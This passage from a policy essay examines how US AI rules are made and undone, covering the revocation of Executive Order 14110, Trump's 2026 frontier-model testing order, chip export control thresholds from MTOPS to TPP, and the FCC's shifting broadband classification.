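The second reading fits the duty of care better, because legislators removed it before seeing it in operation. SB 26-189 contains a better way to review a law. Its duties take effect, but until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. From January 2028, the attorney general must also report each year on the cases he brought and the corrections he allowed. The grace period ends automatically, so the law becomes stricter if the legislature does nothing. But the reporting duty is in the same subsection and expires with it, which leaves time for only two reports. The court's pause could also leave little to include in the first.

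## The US executive order on AI that lasted fifteen months

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, the main federal rule on frontier models, on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with 77 other orders and memoranda. Revoking it took only his signature, whereas Colorado's legislators took two years to replace their state's AI law, before anyone had to comply with it. Several projects connected with the order continued after the revocation, and in June 2026 Trump signed his own order on testing the most capable models before release.

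### What the order asked of developers

The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the full text, which runs to 36 pages and mostly assigns tasks to federal agencies. The main duty for AI companies is in section 4.2. It told the Commerce Department to start requiring reports, within 90 days, from any company that was developing or planned to develop a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies had to report:

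- training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws

The order set interim thresholds of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

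The order did not require anyone to ask permission to train or release a model. Even the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that disliked most of Biden's AI policy, described the duty it imposed as modest.

A president needs a statute to impose a duty on private companies. To require the reports, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry, and collect information from it, for national defence. He used a law on economic emergencies to have Commerce propose rules that would have required cloud computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. In a message to Congress, *House Document 118-75*, Biden tied these rules to an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Using a law on war production to collect AI safety test results was a form of scope expansion, and it let opponents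 argue that Congress had never approved the duty.

### Why Commerce never finished the rule

The order required Commerce to define which models and clusters had to be reported and to update the definition regularly, but set no deadline. The interim thresholds applied until Commerce acted, which kept the reporting duty in force but also removed much of the pressure to write a regulation.

Commerce began with a pilot survey in early 2024 and did not propose a regulation until that September, more than ten months after the order. The regulation would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations. Comments closed in October, and Trump won the election in November. When he took office, Commerce had not finalized either this regulation or the proposed cloud rule.

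The delay is hard to excuse on procedural grounds, because the Defense Production Act exempts regulations issued under it from most rulemaking requirements except a comment period of at least 30 days. But few companies would have noticed the difference at first, since outside estimates put no model released before 2025 above 10^26 operations.

### What it takes to undo each kind of act

Courts can strike down an agency's decision as "arbitrary" under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, but the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency. A president can therefore revoke an order without giving a court good reasons, while an agency that rescinds a regulation must give them.

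The leading case is *State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had dropped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because carmakers planned to install belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. It also held that courts review the repeal of a rule as strictly as a new rule.

*FCC v. Fox* (2009) made it somewhat easier for agencies to change policy. An agency must admit that it is changing its policy and give good reasons, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain itself in more detail if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people rely on the old policy.

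In *Regents* (2020), the Court applied similar demands to a policy that had begun as a memorandum. The first Trump administration had ended a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the United States as children. The Court found that the administration had not properly considered how much those people had come to rely on the programme. An agency may therefore have to justify withdrawing a policy that many people depend on, even if the policy is only guidance.

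Congress can avoid all this with a fast-track resolution under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Agencies must send their final rules to Congress, which then has about 60 working days to pass the resolution. Simple majorities are enough, because senators cannot filibuster it. If an agency sends a rule late in a session, the next Congress gets a fresh period to reject it. After a rejection, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new law allows it. Congress first used the act successfully in 2001, when it took about three weeks to end a rule on workplace injuries that the Labor Department had worked on for roughly a decade.

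| What someone wants to undo | Steps | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president signs another order | A day |
| Guidance or a memorandum | The agency issues a new one, with reasons if people relied on the old | Days to months |
| Proposed regulation | The agency withdraws it or leaves it unfinished | Days, or no action at all |
| Final regulation, through the agency | Draft, White House review, public comment, final rule with reasons, often a lawsuit | One to three years, longer with appeals |
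| Recent final regulation, through Congress | Simple majorities in both houses and the president's signature | Weeks to months |
| Statute | A new statute, usually with 60 votes in the Senate | Months to years, often never |

If Commerce had finished its reporting rule in June 2024, the new administration would probably have needed a year or more to repeal it and would have had to explain why the reports were no longer worth having, though it could have stopped enforcing the rule much sooner. Commerce did not propose the rule until September, which was too late to gain that protection. The Congress that met in January 2025 could reject rules that agencies had submitted since August, and Republicans controlled both houses. A final rule issued that late might even have hurt its supporters' cause, because a resolution rejecting it would have barred later presidents from issuing a similar rule.

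### What outlived the order

Revoking an order does not cancel everything agencies have done under it. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with a new policy of promoting American dominance in AI. It also required an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The new order did not replace the old reporting duty.

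The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order. Congress had required it to do so in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. Trump could not abolish that duty by revoking Biden's order.

Some critics think the framework went well beyond what Congress asked for. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (2024) points out that the Act called for "a risk mitigation framework for deploying artificial intelligence systems". NIST produced 42 pages on possible harms to everyone from individuals to "the planet", including a good deal about bias and equity. Federal agencies and state legislators then built the supposedly voluntary document into their own rules.

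The Act's wording does not support the complaint about bias. The phrase the Foundation quotes comes from a list of NIST's general tasks, which also includes developing standards to test AI for bias. The later subsection that orders the framework requires NIST to define aspects of trustworthiness, and it lists "fairness, bias, ethics" among them, along with safety, security and privacy. The Foundation has a better case on the environment, which is not on that list, though the list is open-ended.

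The Foundation's complaint about how others used the framework is stronger, because the Act calls the framework voluntary. Colorado's first AI law made it a standard for the risk management policies that companies had to adopt. But an elected legislature, not NIST, made that decision and later repealed it. The Foundation is also right that the framework aged fast. NIST drafted it before ChatGPT's release, and it mentions generative AI only twice.

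The Act protects the framework's existence much better than its content. It requires NIST to update the framework periodically, which NIST can do without writing a regulation. The 2025 action plan recommended removing its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Such edits can also affect state law. Texas, for example, gives companies a defence if they follow the latest version of NIST's guidance on generative AI.

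The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. Bills to establish it in law failed, so the new administration could have closed it. Instead, the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI still tests models, but for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its added tasks include evaluating foreign models and opposing foreign regulations that burden American companies.

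**Testing agreements.** In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine their models before release. These did not depend on Biden's order, and both sides had something to gain from them. CAISI later added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. More companies have agreed to such testing under Trump than under Biden, though either side can withdraw.

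The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) states that companies intended to keep their promises on testing and security until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. No such federal regulation has taken effect, so the commitments continue on paper, but nobody can enforce them.

A White House memorandum of March 2024 required federal agencies to assess the impact of any AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Executive Order 14179 gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise it, and the replacement came out in April 2025. The new memorandum is less demanding and encourages agencies to adopt AI faster, but it keeps impact assessments, testing and human oversight for "high-impact" uses, partly because a 2020 statute requires guidance on agencies' use of AI whoever is president.

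No statute required the reporting duty, and no companies wanted it. It was the only one of these measures that could force an AI developer to give the government information.

### The draft that Trump would not sign

In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Mythos to a restricted group of users. According to CSIS, the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order under which models with serious security implications would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe".

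The draft order was much weaker than that. It would have let companies volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. The White House showed the text to companies on Tuesday 19 May and on Wednesday invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. Trump called off the signing about three hours before it was due to start, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) in Lawfare.

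Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had reportedly objected to it, while OpenAI supported it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Tech Policy Press notes that Trump called the order a "blocker", although companies would have been free to ignore it.

Twelve days later he signed an order that Pompilio calls nearly identical to the leaked draft (*White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable changes. The signed order shortened the period of access from 90 days to 30 (some in the industry had wanted 14) and added the secretary of commerce to the officials the agencies must consult.

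JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that officials contrasted the new order with Biden's "top-down" approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in the two orders are similar. But the orders treat developers quite differently, as a comparison with the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) shows.

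| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, until Commerce set another definition | Those that reach a level of cyber capability set by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Can the public see the threshold? | Yes | No, the testing process is classified |
| What developers do | Must report on training, security and tests | May give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
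| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Mainly cyberattacks |
| Licensing | None | None, and the order says that it authorises none |

Trump's order should stay accurate for longer on cyber risks, because its threshold depends on capability and the NSA can raise it as defences improve. But the order would not cover a model that was dangerous only because of its biological capabilities. The threshold is also much harder to contest, because outsiders are not allowed to see it.

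### A voluntary framework that nobody could read

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House announced that they had met the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the framework. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the White House had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview.

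The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. That label conflicts with the order, which rules out mandatory licensing under the framework. But the government has other powers over the same companies. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A company may well consider this when deciding whether to volunteer a model for review.

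On 29 September Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed another agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to have internal controls and to let outside auditors check that their models do not break into other systems. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The agreement names no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private.

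Trump also ordered agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their correspondence and reports. He could not change the term in statutes, including the one that requires the NIST framework.

### Is it good that a president can revoke a safety rule?

One can defend the January 2025 repeal of Biden's order on democratic grounds. Congress had never voted on the reporting duty. The Republican Party promised before the election to repeal the order, and voters then chose its candidate. If one president can create a duty with a signature, it seems fair that the next can end it the same way. Easy reversal also lets a government correct mistakes, as Collingridge advised.

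But Collingridge wanted reversible decisions so that people could learn from the results. Trump revoked the order before the government had published any assessment of how useful the reports were. By the test of legitimacy, he clearly had the authority, but he offered little explanation and no reason specific to AI, and people could challenge the decision only at a later election.

The democratic argument does not apply to the events of May 2026, because no election took place between the draft and its withdrawal. A few people with access to the president objected, and the draft's supporters had no comparable chance to answer them. Rules that can be changed this way give more power to whoever speaks to the president last. The public also had no chance to comment on the version he signed.

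Presidential orders do have the advantage of speed. The administration went from the release of Mythos to a signed order in about two months, and Congress would hardly have acted that fast. The power to drop a predecessor's rule also lets a president change his own policy when the evidence changes, as Trump partly did.

It therefore makes sense to let presidents decide how strictly to treat frontier models, but not whether companies must report on them, because a later government can restore a safety standard but cannot fully recover the reports that companies would have filed in the meantime. From January 2025 until CAISI signed its newer agreements, the federal government had no general right to know what Google, Meta or xAI was training, and no standing agreement with them to test models before release. A president who wants lighter rules still needs that information to judge whether those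 rules are working. A statute could require the reports and let the president decide what to do about them.

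## Chip export controls, rewritten by the agency that runs them

The reporting duty Biden imposed was easy to revoke because no statute required it. A statute does authorize export controls, but it lets the executive branch rewrite the details almost as quickly as a president can replace an executive order. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, issued at least seven rules on AI chips between October 2022 and November 2026. No other American rules on AI have changed so often. Even so, one large gap in the chip rules stayed open for four years.

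### Why Commerce can skip the usual procedure

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review, according to govinfo's copy of the US Code. BIS can therefore issue a chip rule without notice and comment, the procedure most agencies must follow before a regulation takes effect. A chipmaker also can't ask a court to strike down the rule as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, as the insurers did with the seat belt decision in *State Farm*. It can still bring a constitutional claim, and it gets a hearing before BIS fines it.

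The usual justification is that export controls are part of foreign policy and defence, which the Administrative Procedure Act has always treated separately. A practical reason is that foreign buyers would stock up if BIS announced a new limit months ahead.

BIS mostly uses "interim final rules", which take effect first and invite comments afterwards. Parts of the October 2022 rule applied on the day BIS released it and the rest within two weeks, while the public had until 12 December to comment, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022). BIS has no deadline for making such a rule final, so the interim version stays by default. Congress did keep one check by requiring the president to notify two congressional committees in advance, according to PolicyRisk's *§4821 Administrative Procedure*.

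### The supercomputer thresholds

The government had already tried to control computing power in the 1990s by requiring a licence to export computers above a set rating, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Most of the figures below come from McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). Figures from 1996 onward are the thresholds for "tier 3" countries, which included China, Russia and India.

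| Date of change | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for everyone |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 "weighted teraflops", a new measure |

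The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. It needed a large increase to keep separating supercomputers from ordinary computers, because by 2004 a new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 definition of a supercomputer.

In November 1997, Congress passed a law to slow the process down. The law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required exporters to notify Commerce before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If one of several departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the 2,000 figure, but first had to send Congress a report on whether other countries sold such computers, all the military uses they might have, and how those uses would affect national security. The new figure then took effect only after 180 days.

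The wait applied to the notification level, but the president could change the general licensing threshold at once. The wait still made one change almost pointless. President Clinton reported a new notification level of 28,000 MTOPS on 30 August 2000, and the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) gives its effective date as 26 February 2001. By then Clinton had already sent Congress a report raising the level to 85,000. The higher level took effect on 20 March, so the 28,000 level lasted 22 days.

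The second change came faster because Congress had cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000. *Computer Export Controls* (Baumgartner, 2005) reports that computer companies had asked for 30 days and accepted 60 as a compromise.

### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed these decisions repeatedly and found fault each time. It found that the 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its main conclusion, that nobody could control the spread of such computers (GAO's *Export Controls* (1998)).

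GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) went further and called the whole system ineffective. Commerce controlled single machines, but a buyer could link many small computers that needed no licence into clusters. Such clusters had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold Clinton had set that August. Government experts and industry representatives also told GAO that MTOPS no longer measured performance properly.

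The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 had the weakest basis. The president's report predicted that ten named companies would soon sell servers that powerful, each with 32 Intel Itanium processors. When GAO contacted the companies that spring, only Unisys was making such a server. *Export Controls* (GAO, 2002) traces the prediction to the computer industry, which had asked for the increase. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied foreign supply because industry had made its case informally.

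The State Department accepted several of these criticisms but still thought the increase was right because countries could build clusters. That is a serious argument, but an October 2001 Defense Department analysis had found clusters less capable than single large machines. Neither view appeared in the report to Congress, which was supposed to explain the decision.

In 2006 the government finally replaced MTOPS with a formula that counts calculations on 64-bit numbers and gives extra weight to the processors best suited to scientific work. GAO's auditors still could not tell why the government had chosen 0.75 as the new threshold. Of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed for export with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a licence, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

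The Defense Department replied that computing changed too fast for anyone to analyse every military use, and that exported machines were obsolete within three to six years. The auditors answered that a computer too old for the American military could still help another country's weapons programme. The executive branch had raised the threshold to keep up with the market, although Congress had asked about the danger. The two sides disagreed about what the threshold was for, as people now do about compute thresholds for AI models.

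The 1997 law shows the limits of requiring reasons. Congress made the president wait and explain, but didn't say what would happen if the explanation was poor. The auditors found inadequate reports in 2000, 2002 and 2006, but each new threshold still took effect.

### The first AI chip rule and the chips it missed

The 2006 measure was of little use for AI, because AI chips get most of their speed from calculations on short numbers, usually of 16 or 8 bits. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule of October 2022, therefore introduced another. BIS now calls it total processing performance (TPP):

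TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, it has a score for each length, and the highest one counts. Multiplying by length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter numbers, which are quicker to process.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if its score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included the speed condition because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

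Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip when BIS was drafting the rule, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule covered it. Nvidia then made the H800 for China. The H800 has the processing power of the newer H100, with a TPP of about 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the A100's. The rule didn't cover it because Nvidia had slowed its links to 400 gigabytes per second.

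In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself for a chip to be covered. BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The new rule covered chips with a density of at least 5.92 and a TPP of at least 1,600. Without this measure, a company could have sold several small chips in place of one large one. Three chips with a TPP of 4,000 each, for example, add up to 12,000 although none reaches 4,800. If each has an area of 400 square millimetres, its density is 10, so the new rule covers it. Baker McKenzie describes the changes as a response to this kind of workaround.

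A lower category covered less powerful chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, it began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just short of both thresholds.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
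| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

The H20's TPP is 32 points below 2,400, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. It takes about seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H800. The H20 also has fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. TPP does not measure memory speed.

The 2022 rule had the same weakness as SB 1047, since missing one condition was enough to escape it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fixed that within about a year by dropping the link condition, and it gives the public comments it had invited as one reason. Comments can therefore improve a rule even after it takes effect. Haste also caused some mistakes, and in April 2024 BIS had to publish another rule to correct "inadvertent errors" in the 2023 rules, as Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional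 Export Controls* (2024) records.

### A framework withdrawn by press release

The early rules mainly restricted exports to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. In January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency, BIS issued a worldwide framework known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for close allies, and controlled the export of some models' weights for the first time. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that companies had to comply with most of it by 15 May, which was also the last day for comments.

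Two days before that deadline, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. But the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

This seems to have unintentionally cast doubt on an older licence requirement. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement into a section that BIS was now promising not to enforce. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that the older requirement still applied.

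The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they already had "until further notice". Holland & Knight (2026) points out that it did not define those operators or give a timeline. A company that had read the 2025 announcement as not requiring a licence could therefore learn a year later that it had needed one, without learning what BIS would do about it.

### The H20 and the H200

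In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter, without publishing a rule, that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the administration said it would grant the licences. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said this was part of a deal with China over rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

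In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, for a 25% share. BIS put this into a rule in January 2026. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that BIS would judge each licence application separately instead of presuming refusal, and that the terms included a 25% tariff, third-party testing and a cap on volume. Chips qualified if their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Compute Law Blog.

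The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, almost seven times the H20's. It matches the TPP of the H800, which BIS restricted in 2023, and has faster links and memory than the H800. The government allowed the H200 nine months after it blocked the much weaker H20.

The state of trade negotiations explains this sequence better than the technology does. There is a respectable technical argument for raising the limit, because a limit that keeps China a generation behind has to rise as chips improve, as the supercomputer thresholds did, and by 2026 Nvidia was selling chips with more than twice the H200's TPP. But the same argument applied in April 2025, when the H20 was already a generation behind Nvidia's newest chips and far weaker than the H200.

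### Renting the chips instead

None of these rules stopped a Chinese company from renting restricted chips in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, and using them over the internet. BIS had asked for comments on this in October 2023. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill closing the gap, according to Introl, but the bill had not become law when BIS acted in November 2026.

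The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, three days after the public first saw it. Anyone supplying chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless an American company is buying them.

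"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP across a data centre and any others linked to it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would take a little over a year to do a training run of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to do one of 10^26, so the limit leaves Chinese companies very little room to train a frontier model abroad.

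The rule will also affect companies that had been acting within the rules as they understood them. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out. SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, which suggests that many chips were getting past the older controls.

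The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote this rule, rather than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned a week earlier. The public can send comments to BIS until 19 January 2027, but it is unclear whether the officials who made the decisions will read them.

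### From gap to repair

BIS can publish a rule in days, but it has usually taken much longer to decide on one.

| Gap | Open from | Repaired | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTOPS was a poor measure of performance | November 1995, when a government-funded study called it one | April 2006 | Over 10 years |
| Slow links exempted the H800 | October 2022 | November 2023 | 13 months |
| The H20 fell just below the 2023 limits | November 2023 | April 2025, but reversed in July | 17 months |
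| Nobody was sure which rule covered Chinese subsidiaries abroad | May 2025 | May 2026 | 12 months |
| Chinese companies could rent chips abroad | October 2022 | November 2026 | 49 months |

BIS didn't use notice and comment in the four AI cases, so that process caused none of the delay. The H800 is the best example of fast updating. BIS had to find out that Nvidia had designed around the rule, choose new measures and get other departments to agree, and this took about as long as an ordinary agency might take to go from a proposed rule to a final one.

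### What the speed costs

Changes to the rules hurt companies first. Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20 to comply with published limits and lost the right to sell each chip within about a year of its launch. Nvidia may deserve limited sympathy, because it built the chips to sit just under a security limit. But data centre operators in Southeast Asia did nothing of the kind, and in less than two years they have had to plan around a worldwide licensing system, its abandonment and a new licence requirement.

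Foreign governments are in a similar position, because they can't be sure that the terms they negotiate will last. In October 2024 BIS offered foreign data centres a way to qualify for chips without individual licences if their governments gave security assurances (Export Compliance Daily (2024)). It revised the scheme three months later as part of the Diffusion Rule. The same problem arose with the supercomputer controls in 2002, when the United States raised its threshold without the agreement of the 32 other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates such controls. State Department officials told the auditors that this could make later agreements harder to reach.

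BIS explains its rules, sometimes at length, but nobody can insist on a good explanation. In the remote-access rule, for example, BIS calls its new control "a logical extension of existing controls" without explaining why it came four years after the first of them. Morrison Foerster also thinks BIS makes contestable claims in the rule about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. An affected company would normally ask a court to review such claims, but under this statute it mostly can't.

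Trade bargaining makes the rules even harder to judge. A president may reasonably use chips as leverage, since foreign policy is one of the purposes of export controls. But if the government blocks a chip as a danger to national security and then allows it in return for magnets and a share of the revenue, nobody outside the government can tell whether the limit was accurate. GAO's *Export Controls* similarly criticized the executive branch for never clearly stating which security interests its supercomputer thresholds protected.

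### Could a slower procedure have kept up?

Defenders of the exemption answer that it could not. Full rulemaking often takes one to three years, about as long as Nvidia takes to bring out a new generation of chips. If BIS had proposed its second rule in October 2023 and finished it in 2025, Chinese companies would have had two more years to buy H800s, and the public proposal would have given them a reason to buy quickly. The supercomputer controls support this argument, because the 180-day wait left the notification level out of date before it took effect.

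This argument is convincing for technical limits that a chipmaker can design around in a few months. For those, it makes sense for the agency to act first and take comments later, provided it then uses the comments, as BIS did in 2023.

The case for skipping public comment is much less convincing for the larger decisions. The Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to prepare, so secrecy was not the reason for skipping a real comment period. BIS also knew about the rental gap by October 2023. It could have published a proposal in 2024, answered the comments and still finished before November 2026.

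## Old statutes reread by agencies

The Bureau of Industry and Security usually publishes a new rule when it changes the chip controls, but other agencies have changed what a law does just by reinterpreting it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and internet companies, has reversed its reading of the same two definitions three times since 2002. In 2026, the Defense Department used two anti-sabotage statutes to exclude Anthropic, an American supplier that had refused a contract term. The same year, the Federal Trade Commission applied its general consumer protection power to AI safety incidents.

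### Two definitions and one internet connection

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 sorts services into two categories. A "telecommunications service" carries information of the customer's choosing for a fee, without changing its form or content, as a telephone line does. Its provider is a common carrier, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms. An "information service" lets customers store, process, retrieve or otherwise handle information via telecommunications, and it is exempt from the common-carrier duties.

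Broadband fits both definitions fairly well. It carries data unchanged between a customer and a website, but it also lets the customer retrieve information, and the provider usually adds some processing, such as looking up a site's numerical address. The classification determines whether the FCC can impose net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful sites or charging them for faster delivery.

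| Year | The FCC's label for broadband | Majority on the FCC | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Information service (cable broadband only) | Republican | The Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | Democratic | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service | Republican | The D.C. Circuit upheld most of it in 2019 |
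| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Democratic | The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, struck it down in January 2025 |

### Why courts accepted opposite answers

Courts could uphold both labels because of *Chevron* (1984). The Reagan administration had changed its reading of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act so that a whole factory could count as one source of pollution. The Supreme Court allowed the change and set out a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judges would have chosen another.

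The FCC's 2002 decision reached the Supreme Court in *Brand X* (2005), named after a small internet provider that wanted to use the cable companies' lines. Cable companies plainly used telecommunications to deliver internet access, but the legal question was whether they were "offering" telecommunications to customers. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, compared them to a car dealer, who offers cars but does not separately offer engines. Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that a pizzeria that delivers does offer delivery. The majority thought "offering" could have either meaning, so it deferred to the FCC.

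*Brand X* also held that an agency could depart from a court's earlier reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency that changed its own reading could still claim deference, as long as it explained the change. The ambiguity in "offering" therefore let each new FCC majority reverse the previous one's reading. Thomas himself wrote in 2020 that he had come to think *Brand X* was wrong.

In 2014, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FCC could not impose what amounted to common-carrier duties on companies it had classified as information services. The FCC responded in 2015 by changing the classification. It argued that people now bought broadband mainly to reach other companies' sites and apps, so the provider's own email and home page mattered less than they had in 2002. It also waived many of the telephone-era requirements that came with the new classification.

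In 2017 the next majority switched back. It gave more weight to functions such as address look-up and the temporary storage of popular pages, which it counted as information processing. The D.C. Circuit upheld both decisions because it asked only whether each was reasonable.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a federal statute means, and they may no longer treat ambiguity as an implied grant of power to the agency. They can still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it, which the FCC did not do with broadband.

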